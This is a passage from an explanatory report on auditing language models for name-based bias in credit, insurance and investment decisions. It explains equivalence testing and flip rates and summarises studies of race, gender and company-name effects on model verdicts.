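Suppose that in another invented test of 400 files, the model approves 19 only under Hartley and 17 only under Karahan. The net shift is 0.5 points and McNemar's statistic is 0.1, which is far from significant. But the 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 3.4 points, so the Karahan name could still be reducing approvals by three in every hundred applications.

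An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that there is a meaningful shift, whereas a standard significance test assumes there is none. The tester sets a margin in advance, such as 2 points in either direction, then tests the claim that the true shift is at least 2 points in favour of Hartley and the claim that it is at least 2 points in favour of Karahan. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the conclusion that any shift is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies between −2 and 2.

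In the test with 19 and 17 flips, the 90% interval is about −2.0 to 3.0, so the model fails. If a test of 2,000 files found 92 flips one way and 88 the other, the net shift would be 0.2 points, the interval would be −0.9 to 1.3, and the model would pass. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses a stricter standard, reporting equivalence between groups of speakers only if a 99% interval for the difference in a detector's accuracy lies within 2 points of zero.

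*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies equivalence testing to models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In 16 published claims that a smaller model matched the original, no one had declared a numerical margin in advance. Singh's planning formula gives 1,392 pairs for a 9% flip rate and a 2-point margin, but that is too few for the stated 80% power. When the true shift is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction, so the test has only about a 60% chance of passing. Reaching 80% takes about 1,930 pairs.

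The margin is a policy decision. On 10,000 applications, a 2-percentage-point drop in the approval rate is a net loss of 200 approvals. A bank that finds this unacceptable needs a tighter margin, which requires testing many more files.

A test could also be passed because opposite effects cancel out. In 145 comparisons that Singh collected, two models had exactly the same overall accuracy, yet in 128 of them the models got different questions right. Similarly, a name could help strong applications and harm weak ones. Reporting the flip rate alongside the net shift, and splitting both by strength of evidence, would reveal this.

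### Scoring files separately or side by side

A tester could instead put the Hartley and Karahan files in one prompt and ask which applicant is the better risk. This makes small preferences easier to detect, but it tests a different decision. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that models judging the quality of texts favoured superficial features, such as length and an authoritative tone, more strongly when comparing texts directly than when scoring each one alone.

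According to *Split and Merge* (2023), a model comparing two answers may favour the first or second regardless of content, a bias that cannot arise when it sees one answer at a time. If a model always picks the first file and the tester always puts Hartley first, Hartley wins every comparison. Running each comparison in both orders would reveal the mistake, because each name would then win half.

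A model that directly compares otherwise identical files can also tie them every time, as happened in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings. Most banks assess loan applications one by one, so separate scoring is the natural choice for Calder. An investment firm that asks a model to rank ten companies should test rankings, with the order shuffled and some real differences between the files.

### Signs of a faulty test

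Errors in handling the model's answers can outweigh any effect of the names. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's text, and the model's measured accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Discarding refusals can also distort the result. If the model refuses to assess weak applications only when they carry the name Karahan, the remaining Karahan applications look stronger. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) left refusals and unclear answers out of its bias scores but reported their rates, so readers could check whether the rates differed between versions.

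| Fault | Effect on the result | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model during the test | Mixes the verdicts of two models | Early files give different approval rates when rerun at the end |
| The program misreads verdicts | Creates or hides flips | A hand-checked sample disagrees with the recorded verdicts |
| Refusals are more common under one name | Removes different files from each side | Non-answer rates differ between names |
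| The system returns stored answers | Understates the noise | Reruns match word for word although randomness is on |
| Nearly every file is an easy approval | Leaves little room for an effect | Almost all files win approval under both names |
| One unusual name drives the average | Looks like an effect on the whole group | The gap shrinks when the tester drops that name |
| The result depends on the prompt's wording | Doesn't carry over to a revised prompt | The gap changes under an equivalent wording |
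| The tester stops once the result is significant | Produces false alarms | The number of files differs from the written plan |

Gaebler and colleagues checked the wording problem by rerunning their GPT-3.5 audit with several rephrased prompts, and the general pattern persisted.

### *When Names Change Verdicts*

*When Names Change Verdicts*, published in March 2026, used the flip rate to compare names with other cues that should not affect a decision. The researchers wrote 3,000 short scenarios covering ten kinds of decision and made one of three types of change to each. For example, a demographic change replaced "James Smith" with "Jamal Washington", an authority change replaced a Harvard study with one from a community college, and a framing change reworded a 95% survival rate as a 5% death rate.

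Eleven models each judged ten scenarios for every combination of decision and change, once in the original version and once in the altered one. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped, averaged across the models.

| Decision | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lending | 0.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Insurance | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Investment | 4.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of all ten | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

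Across all changes, the models' flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B.

Despite its title, the study found that names changed verdicts less often than noise did. The researchers estimated the noise at about 5%, using 300 pairs of scenarios that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym. The demographic flip rate was lower in all ten kinds of decision and averaged 2.2%. That is less than half the estimated noise, which suggests that the control pairs were a poor match. Replacing "significant" with "substantial" may change a verdict more often than replacing a name. Resubmitting unchanged scenarios would have given a clearer baseline.

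The samples were also small. With ten scenarios per combination, a single flip moves a model's rate by 10 points. The researchers pooled the models to get about 110 pairs per combination, but they calculated confidence intervals as if these pairs were independent. If the models all judged the same ten scenarios, the true uncertainty is larger. Even if the pairs were independent, the 0.0% for lending is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.4%. The study also doesn't report the direction of the flips, so the 4.7% for investment, about five flips, could be five verdicts against the same group or an almost even split.

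The authority result for investment is too large to be noise, with an interval from 15.7% to 31.5%. But some of the flips may be reasonable, since an investor can have good reason to trust a bank's leading analyst over an anonymous blog.

The researchers also built 200 scenarios from real US criminal records and changed the defendant's name or race. GPT-5.2's verdict flipped in 7.5% of them, compared with 2.0% for demographic changes in the invented scenarios. The model's verdicts may be more sensitive to names in real records than in invented scenarios, but the interval for the real records, 4.6% to 12.0%, includes the noise estimate.

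## Testing credit and insurance decisions about people

US mortgages are well suited to name tests because lenders disclose data on individual applications. A tester can keep the real incomes, debts and loan amounts and change only the applicant's race or name.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each of 1,000 loan applications from 2022, and at what interest rate. The public data leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned them. Each application appeared six times, once for every combination of credit score (640, 715 or 790) and stated race (Black or white). The prompt was a short list of facts, and the model replied with two numbers. The team revised the paper in August 2025, and Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) presented the same main estimates under the same title in January 2026.

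### What the mortgage regression measures

Bowen and colleagues estimated the effect of race with this equation:

answer = a × credit score + b × Black + loan effect + error

"Black" is 1 if the applicant's stated race is Black and 0 if it is white. The loan effect is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 applications. It accounts for everything an application's six versions share, so b compares versions of the same loan. Because every loan appears equally often under each race, b is the average difference between the Black and white versions.

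The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances (b = −0.085). It also set their interest rates 35 basis points higher.

To put these gaps in familiar terms, Bowen and colleagues converted them into credit-score points. One standard deviation of the score, 61 points, raised approvals by 4.3 percentage points:

0.085 / 0.043 × 61 ≈ 120 points

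The same calculation for interest rates gives about 30 points. The 120-point figure is less reliable because it averages across both races, and approval rates rose by only 1.9 percentage points per standard deviation for white applicants, compared with 6.7 for Black applicants. Using the white figure gives about 270 points, which is more than the whole range tested, and using the Black figure gives 77. The approval gap itself doesn't depend on this choice.

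The gap was widest for weak applications. At a credit score of 654, one standard deviation below average, the gap was 13.3 points for approvals and 47 basis points for interest rates. On an average loan over 30 years, the rate gap would cost a Black borrower roughly $35,000. The approval gap also grew to about 15 points for applicants with unusually high debts relative to income, and to about 13 for those borrowing an unusually large share of the property's value.

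In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, by contrast, the gap was larger for strong applications. The mortgage pattern may be partly a ceiling effect, because GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of white applicants, which left little room for a gap among strong applications. But interest rates had more room to vary, and they followed the same pattern. This gives Calder a reason to pay particular attention to files with mixed evidence.

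Bowen and colleagues checked whether the model could have been using race as a clue to real risk, using 1,000 approved loans with known credit scores and repayment records. When the prompt left out race, the model's rates for Black borrowers were not reliably higher after the researchers accounted for credit score, debt and loan size relative to property value. When the prompt included race, the rates were 43 basis points higher. The researchers found no evidence that Black borrowers were more likely to fall behind on payments, but that estimate was uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The evidence that the race label raised rates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that repayment risk didn't justify the higher rates.

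### Names and cities in place of a race label

Calder's file doesn't state anyone's race, so a test that replaces the race label with a name matches it more closely. Bowen and colleagues ran such a test, using names that more than 80% of survey respondents had seen as Black or white. They also ran a version that named a city instead, using the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state.

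| Signal in the application | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated race | 8.5 | 35 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 |
| City | 0.3 (not significant) | 6 |

The approval gap produced by names was about 15% as large as the one produced by stating race, and the interest rate gap was about 29% as large. The estimate of the approval gap from names is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 2.3 points. As with stated race, the gaps were larger at lower credit scores.

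GPT-4 Turbo may sometimes have failed to infer race from a name, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, since Morla and colleagues found that models identified the intended race of their test names almost perfectly. The model may also have treated a line reading "Race: Black" as information to use in its decision because the line appeared among the income and debt figures. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

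The city result is harder to interpret. In twelve states, the two cities' shares of Black residents differed by less than five percentage points, so the city was a weak signal of race. Cities also differ in other ways that can matter to a mortgage lender, even when the income and property value on the form are the same.

### An experiment on older models

Bowen and colleagues also tested seven other models on applications that stated the applicant's race. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved Black applicants 31.9 percentage points less often, and the 2024 version 8.3 points less often. The gap was 9.8 points for Claude 3 Opus but 1.1 points for the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. GPT-4 showed no reliable approval gap, and the two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. All eight models set higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 7 to 47 basis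 points.

Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer within ten attempts to only 74% of the applications marked Black, compared with nearly all of those marked white.

The experiment used only GPT-4 Turbo for the name and city tests. It therefore gives one estimate of how names affect mortgage decisions, from a model that developers have since replaced several times.

### Credit decisions by newer models

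In the closest test on models from 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 names on each of 12 consumer credit files and gave the files to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models approved 56% of the files, and no other group's names were approved at a reliably different rate from White names.

When the models instead rated each application from 1 to 5, those with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names (interval 0.016 to 0.074), equivalent to one application in 22 gaining one point. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in 400 tests. After correction for 36 planned comparisons, the threshold for the strongest result was about one in 700, so this difference narrowly missed it.

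The ratings test could reliably detect differences of about 0.042 points, so a sizeable penalty for Black names would have shown up. But it used only 12 short files, and most of the models had their reasoning switched off. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models in a hiring test, the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Other recent tests also found little difference between demographic groups. In Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage test, Gemma 3 12B's approval rates for Black and White names stayed close across credit scores, without the wider gap that GPT-4 Turbo showed at low scores. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 changed no verdicts after a demographic swap in any of the ten kinds of decision, though each model judged only about ten scenarios of each kind.

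Morla and colleagues tested four models and found consistent differences between groups only in hiring, where White men's names scored lowest. These differences were much smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs.

An early draft of that study reported a substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake. The researchers compared the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and found a ratio of about 2.4. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so they would have seen a similar ratio even if names had no effect. A bank that tests six names should compare their spread with the spread of six unchanged runs.

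### Insurance claims with and without a name

In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues tested six models on 1,388 car insurance claims. Each claim included a photograph of the vehicle and details of its value and cover. The models judged how bad the damage was, whether the claim was eligible and how much to pay.

The experiment used a 4 × 2 × 2 design, with 16 versions of every claim and 133,248 judgments in all. The gender field read Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified. The prompt either included or omitted a written description of the accident, and either included or omitted the claimant's name. The names were James, Mary, Alex and Taylor, one for each entry in the gender field.

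When the prompt included both the name and the description, no model showed a reliable difference in how it treated men and women. Across all test conditions, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet showed no reliable gaps, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each showed one. GPT-5 paid $136 more on average for the Not Specified group than for the Male group when the prompt included a name but no description. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap was a difference of less than two percentage points in eligibility.

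GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models tested, had seven, all in the amount paid.

| Name | Description | Reliable gaps in GPT-4o's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not Specified $157 above Female and $142 above Non-binary |
| Yes | No | Not Specified $147 above Male, $288 above Female and $242 above Non-binary; Male $128 above Female |
| No | Yes | Non-binary $236 above Male |
| No | No | None |

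These are modest sums for a single claim. In the sample claim that Huang and colleagues print, the policy pays up to $6,803, so $288 would be about 4% of the limit. But a mid-sized American car insurer handles more than 165,000 claims a year, according to a figure they cite. If women made half of those claims, underpaying each of their claims by $128 would total more than $10 million a year.

The role of the name is unclear from the table. Every Not Specified claimant with a name was called Taylor, and the advantage for Not Specified was no longer reliable once the name was removed. GPT-4o may therefore have been reacting to "Taylor" rather than to the missing gender. Using several names for each gender entry would have separated these two explanations. Huang and colleagues note that they did not directly test whether the gaps changed between versions of the prompt. A gap can be significant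 with the name but not without it, even if the name made little difference.

### Tests that favour women and minorities

Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people whose documents differed in content. In one of the 12 decisions with a desirable outcome, the models chose which of two applicants should receive a mortgage. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither gender had better documents overall.

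The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. They favoured women significantly in 10 of the 12 decisions, including the mortgage, and the two exceptions were medical. Removing the gender field but leaving the names reduced the figure to 54.1%, so names alone produced most of the preference. The models chose White candidates very slightly less often, but this effect disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity.

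These percentages are not comparable with a gap in approval rates, because a slight preference can decide between two nearly equal applicants even if the model would approve both when judging them separately. The models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time, so the order of the applicants mattered about as much as gender.

In the hiring audit that Knowledge at Wharton describes, models judged candidates one at a time. The researchers changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. These models also favoured women and minority candidates, often by only a few percentage points, but the differences persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the transcripts or described the school district as mostly White. Prasanna Tambe worked on this audit and co-wrote Gaebler and colleagues' study of teaching applications, so the two may not be independent evidence.

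Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern for gender in their résumé audit. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. The other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no reliable difference.

### Why the direction varies

Both the Wharton researchers and Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some models when training them against bias. Among the models Gao and colleagues tested, those that favoured Black names also tended to favour women, which is some evidence for this because a common cause such as training would produce that pattern.

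But training can't be the whole explanation, because the same model can favor Black applicants in one test and disfavor them in another. Llama 3.1 8B had the strongest preference for Black names in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, but it gave Black applicants higher interest rates in Cook and Kazinnik's mortgage test. The tests involved different tasks, and Cook and Kazinnik stated the applicant's race instead of implying it with a name. Either difference could be responsible.

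There is good evidence that measured bias depends on how a prompt signals a person's group. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with a name, keeping the model and the loans the same, the approval gap fell from 8.5 points to 1.3. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a much larger test by Tonneau and co-workers, with 14.8 million prompts. In that test, different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers, and both the size and direction of the measured bias varied with the signal.

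The size of the bias also depends on the task. Rozado asked the same models to choose people for undesirable outcomes, such as layoffs and evictions. They picked the man 51.3% of the time, which still favours women but by much less. A bank's test of loan approvals therefore may not show how a model would choose which borrower to pursue for late payments.

Pairwise comparison has less support as an explanation. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models preferred women's résumés in pairs but treated women and men more equally when they judged résumés separately. Vohra and Ravikiran tested the idea on credit files by comparing separate ratings with rankings of four applicants. For Black names, results from the two formats differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.29, so a moderate effect remains possible. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, whereas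 Rozado's models had to pick one person.

### Fields that deserve some weight

If a test changes only the name in a question about a person's merits, the model's answer shouldn't change. Other details linked to a group, such as a postcode or an occupation, may deserve some weight. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) measured whether models give such details as much weight as the evidence supports.

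Wu and Xiao had four language models choose which of two simulated patients to treat first. Some fields in the patients' data tended to be higher in one of two groups, although the prompt never mentioned the groups. They generated the data, so they knew exactly how well each field predicted risk. They replaced one patient's group-linked values with the values that patient would have had in the other group, and measured how much the probability of choosing the patient changed. For comparison, they fitted a standard statistical model to the same 80 labelled examples that the language models saw.

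When the group-linked fields predicted nothing, the statistical model's choices did not shift on average, but the language models' choices shifted by 21 to 29 percentage points. The researchers then made the fields more predictive in steps, until the statistical model's choices shifted by 23 points, and the language models hardly adjusted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's choices shifted by 24 points when the right amount was zero, and by 21 points when it was 23. These two results would look almost the same in an audit that recorded only the size of the shift, although the first is an error and the second is about right.

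Labeling was part of the problem, since the same categories had more influence when they were labeled "level 1" to "level 4" than when they had arbitrary two-letter codes. The difference ranged from 5 to 17 points, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash it could have been chance. In a separate test on real hospital records, changing a patient's insurer from a private company to Medicaid moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices by 40 points, although the researchers' rule supported a change of only 10.

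These results are more relevant to the fields a bank adds to a file than to names. Names have no natural order from low to high, so the results don't show how a model would treat "Karahan". But if Calder's file rated Oldham "area risk level 3", the model might give that rating far more weight than the bank's default records justify. The bank could estimate the right weight from those records and compare it with how much the model's verdicts change when the level changes.

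### Size and direction

Three of these tests used names to signal race in credit applications and compared Black names with White ones directly. They are the best evidence of how a model would judge a loan file that doesn't state the applicant's race.

| Test | Models | Result for Black names compared with White names |
|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Approval 1.3 points lower; interest rate 10 basis points higher |
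| Tripathy and Buckmann | Gemma 3 12B | Approval 0.14 points lower, well within chance |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra | No reliable difference in approval; rating 0.045 points higher out of 5, not significant after correction |

Together, these results suggest that a name usually moves average approval by about a point or less, and that newer models no longer show a clear penalty for Black names. The large gaps come from older models given prompts that stated the person's race. The hiring and pairwise tests also show that a model may favour the group a bank expects it to penalise, so a test should check for shifts in both directions.

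The evidence for Calder is more limited. The names in these credit tests signal American racial and ethnic groups, the loans are mostly mortgages and consumer credit, and the files are short. None of the tests used Turkish names or a small company's full accounts.

A bank that runs its own test should plan for a small effect. Detecting a shift of one percentage point takes roughly 1,150 pairs if the model's flip rate is about 1.5%, as low as Gemma 3 12B's, and far more if it is 9%. A pilot of a few hundred files would give the bank a rough estimate of the flip rate before it pays for the full test.

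## Testing judgments about companies

A language model's training text probably contains nothing about Yusuf Karahan, but it may contain thousands of articles about Toyota or Google. Researchers who change a company's name are therefore mostly testing the effect of what the model has learned about that company, its industry or its country. The early tests used stock-market news to check whether a model's judgment was based on the headline or on the company it named.

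### Headlines with the name removed

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good news for a company's short-term share price ("yes"), bad news ("no") or "unknown". They then replaced the company's name, and products such as "Xbox", with "Blahblahblah" and asked again. They simulated trading on the answers, buying the shares after a yes, betting against them after a no, and holding each position for about a day.

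Trading on GPT-3.5's judgments of headlines from January 2015 to September 2021 earned more when the headlines were anonymised. The original names should have had an advantage, because the model's training text covered those years and could include what happened next. On Reuters headlines about large American companies, the anonymised versions returned 13.84 basis points a day and the originals 10.74. On a broader set covering 6,723 companies, the figures were 30.97 and 25.08, but that difference was only borderline significant.

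When general knowledge about a company interferes with a model's reading of the text, Glasserman and Lin call it the *distraction effect*. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 judged this to be bad news for Allergan, but good news when "Blahblahblah" replaced Allergan's name. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, then fell 15% after the deal collapsed six months later. The model may have drawn on its knowledge of the collapse, which didn't help predict how the shares would move the next day.

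The breakdown of the Reuters headlines also gives something close to a flip rate. GPT-3.5's answer changed for about 13% of headlines, nearly always between "unknown" and a definite answer. It gave a definite answer for 33% of headlines with the company name and 26% without it. Complete reversals like the Allergan one made up only about 0.3%.

The evidence is weaker for headlines published after the model's training data ended. The anonymised Reuters headlines still did better, but only with borderline significance, and in the broader set the originals did better by an amount that could be due to chance. Much of the distraction probably came from training data about events after the headlines were published. A model can't have such data when a bank uses it to assess a new loan application, but an out-of-date reputation could still distort its judgment.

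### Earnings reports with the name added

Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, took about 10,000 passages on financial performance from the reports of companies listed in Tokyo. Seven models rated each passage from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), once with a prompt that named the company and once with a prompt that didn't. These percentages, calculated from their counts, cover six of the models. The seventh, Qwen2-7B, produced too few valid pairs of ratings to compare.

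| Model | Ratings that changed | Higher with the name | Lower with the name |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32.6 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19.3 | 3.0 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.3 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.5 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Nearly all the changes were of a single point, and some were probably noise. The study reports no repeat runs with an unchanged prompt, so the amount of noise is unknown. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise in two newer models, which labelled company documents bearish, neutral or bullish. When the models were given the same document again, the label changed for 7.0% of quarterly filings and 5.7% of earnings calls. If Gemini 1.5 Flash was about as inconsistent, noise would account for roughly half of its changes.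 The comparison is loose because the models, documents and rating scale differ.

Adding the name mostly raised GPT-4o's ratings and mostly lowered Claude 3 Haiku's on the same set of reports, a pattern that noise can't easily explain. But the models might have been reacting to the presence of any name in the prompt. Testing a made-up company name in the same position would have shown how much of the shift came from knowledge of the real company. The names may also have been visible in both versions. The sample passage that Nakagawa and colleagues print mentions the Nissan Group, so a model could have recognised the company even when the prompt didn't name it, which would make the measured effect too small.

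### Sentences that settle the answer

An earnings report leaves room for judgment, so a changed rating isn't always a mistake. Elbouanani and colleagues wrote sentences that were each meant to have only one right label, whatever company they named. In one, executives at company X face charges of widespread accounting fraud, so the right label is "fraud" whether X is Google or a railway in Cameroon. They put each of 1,200 companies into about 4,100 sentences and tested 16 open models in English, Russian and Chinese, with four prompt styles. That gave about 945 million results for companies alone.

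The models rated financial risk on four levels, product quality on five and the severity of a regulatory violation on six. They also judged whether a sentence was positive, neutral or negative about the company.

The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each label, and not just the label it chose. For financial risk, "no risk" counts as 4, "low" as 3, "moderate" as 2 and "high" as 1. The raw score is the average of these values, weighted by the probabilities. If a model gives "high" a probability of 90% and "moderate" 10%, the raw score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The next step compares this with the scores of all 1,200 companies in the same sentence:

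standardised score = (company's raw score − average raw score) / standard deviation of the raw scores

A company's final score is the average over all the sentences. A positive score means the name drew more favourable answers than the average company's name.

This score can't show how many verdicts change. Take two invented sentences about financial risk:

| | Average raw score | Standard deviation | Company's raw score | Standardised score | Label for an average company | Label for this company |
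|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Sentence A | 1.10 | 0.02 | 1.12 | +1 | High | High |
| Sentence B | 1.40 | 0.40 | 1.80 | +1 | High | Moderate |

The name moves two percentage points of probability from "high" to "moderate" in sentence A, which leaves the label unchanged, and 40 points in sentence B, which changes it. Both shifts count as +1 because dividing by the standard deviation removes their size.

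### Which companies gained and lost

Western companies averaged 0.045, and companies from the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) averaged −0.023. The gap of 0.068 standard deviations would equal about 0.001 points on the four-point risk scale in sentence A and 0.027 points in sentence B. Elbouanani and colleagues report a medium-sized effect, but they compare the gap with the variation between companies' final scores, which is small because each score is averaged over thousands of sentences. The gap is therefore a consistent tendency but a poor guide to how far any one answer moves.

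Scores for individual companies differed much more. Google scored highest, at +0.82, followed by Microsoft at +0.69. PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, scored lowest, at −0.59, and TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, scored −0.28. Google's lead can't come from a model favouring its own maker, because Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere built the 16 models. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which studied how AI systems treat controversies about their creators, also found no reliable partiality when models from seven companies acted as judges.

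The direction of the bias often depended on the question. Financial companies scored +0.103 on product quality but −0.139 on violations, so the models tended to treat the same sentence about misconduct as more serious when it named a bank. Agricultural companies had the opposite pattern. European firms did well on quality and badly on violations, while African firms did badly on quality and better on violations. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that the models associate prominence with scrutiny, since the press reports both the successes and the scandals of well-known companies. They did not test this against how much coverage each company received.

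Across companies, countries and politicians together, the average effect, measured as distance from zero, was 0.105 for larger models and 0.076 for smaller ones. Because the standardisation is done separately for each model and sentence, a higher figure means that the same names came out above or below average more consistently. It doesn't show that names moved a larger model's probabilities further. The same caution applies to the comparison between languages, where the figure was 0.203 in English and less than half that in Chinese and Russian.

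### From probabilities to final labels

These results seem to conflict with those of Wang and Song, who tested commercial models and found that they never answered from memory when the text contradicted it. Part of the explanation is that a final label doesn't show small changes in the model's probabilities. After reading "PDVSA", a model can assign a slightly higher probability to calling a violation "major" and still answer "moderate" every time.

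The effect on accuracy suggests that this was common. Elbouanani and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 when every label is right. The largest average fall they report for a company was 0.04, for an Ethiopian state defence firm, and most names stayed close to the average. However, F1 can stay level when a model swaps one wrong label for another. This could easily have happened in the violation task, where the average F1 was only 0.375 and the models often disagreed with the intended label whatever the company was called. The difference between "major" and "severe" is a matter of degree, so some of these sentences probably left more room for judgment than the researchers assumed.

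The effect of a name also depends on the kind of question. A model can read someone's occupation directly from a text that calls them a plumber, but it has to judge how risky a company is from a description of late payments. In Wang and Song's tests, Gemini never supplied facts such as occupation from memory, yet it rated famous people slightly higher for leadership.

Elbouanani and colleagues' newest model dates from April 2025, and they left out closed commercial systems because of the cost. Their models answered with a single token, so they couldn't reason about the evidence first. Nakagawa and colleagues found that final ratings from commercial models can change as well, at least in models from 2023 and 2024, so the effect isn't limited to open models or to probabilities.

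GPT-4o changed fewer ratings than GPT-3.5, but this may be because a more capable model is less noisy, not because it relies less on names. Specialised training does not guarantee less reliance on names either. In *Are LLMs Rational Investors?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models and found more pronounced biases in those built for finance, though they measured financial bias in general and not just bias from company names.

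None of these studies varied the length of a document while keeping the evidence the same. Glasserman and Lin used headlines, Nakagawa and colleagues used passages, and Elbouanani and colleagues used single sentences. Elbouanani and colleagues say they don't know whether longer texts would weaken or strengthen the effect. A forty-page loan file contains more evidence, but it also repeats the company's name many more times.

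### Buy or sell

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. Every argument predicted a 5% price move, up or down. The models had to choose "buy" or "sell", and judged each stock ten times with the arguments in random order. The researchers repeated the procedure three times.

Lee and colleagues report a score from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). Converted into the share of "buy" answers, their results for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies are:

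| Model | Largest companies | Smallest companies | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 4 Scout | 94.5% | 92.0% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.5% | 83.0% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0% | 64.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.0% | 58.5% | 11.5 |
| Mistral Small | 64.0% | 55.0% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | 42.0% | 12.5 |

Five of the six models also chose "buy" most often for technology companies. GPT-4.1 chose it 56.5% of the time for technology companies and 38.5% of the time for companies in consumer staples, such as food and household goods.

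The test changed more than the company's name, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote separate arguments for each stock. Its case for buying a technology company may have been more persuasive than its case for buying a food company, even though both predicted 5%. Using the same arguments for different companies would have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the writing quality.

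Lee and colleagues then took the stocks that each model favoured most and strengthened the case against them. When all the arguments opposed the model's preference, every model almost always reversed its decision. Reversals were much rarer when some supporting arguments remained, for example two against three opposing ones. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 were especially resistant, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more to the majority of the arguments.

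That resistance may have little to do with the company. DeepSeek-V3 chose "buy" more than 80% of the time even in its least favoured sector, so it may tend to choose "buy" for any stock. In a related test of investment styles, most models reversed less than 60% of the time even when the opposing argument predicted a move of 15% and the supporting one only 5%. Lee and colleagues warn that their design works less well on models that reason before answering, which can detect that the evidence is unbalanced.

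When a model is given no document, it can judge a company only by its name and what it associates with that name. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models*, asked Qwen models which of two American companies was the better investment. The models were more confident in companies with a high market value and plenty of free cash flow, and industry accounted for between 52% and 67% of the variation in confidence. A preference for companies with strong cash flow isn't unreasonable, but it becomes a problem if it persists after the model has read accounts showing that the smaller company is just as sound. The CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, warns that such tendencies could tilt portfolios towards shares that many investors already hold.

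### The same Chinese companies in two models

Two models can also judge a company differently because one was trained on more text about it. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, gave the names and ticker symbols of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen to an American model, GPT-4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. For each company, the models predicted the share price and earnings per share six months ahead and wrote a short description of the business.

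GPT-4.1's answers were more optimistic than DeepSeek's on all three tasks. Its price predictions were 2.4 yuan higher on average (about 12.5% of the average actual price), and its earnings predictions were 0.40 yuan a share higher. Its price errors were also about 12% larger, and its earnings errors about 68% larger.

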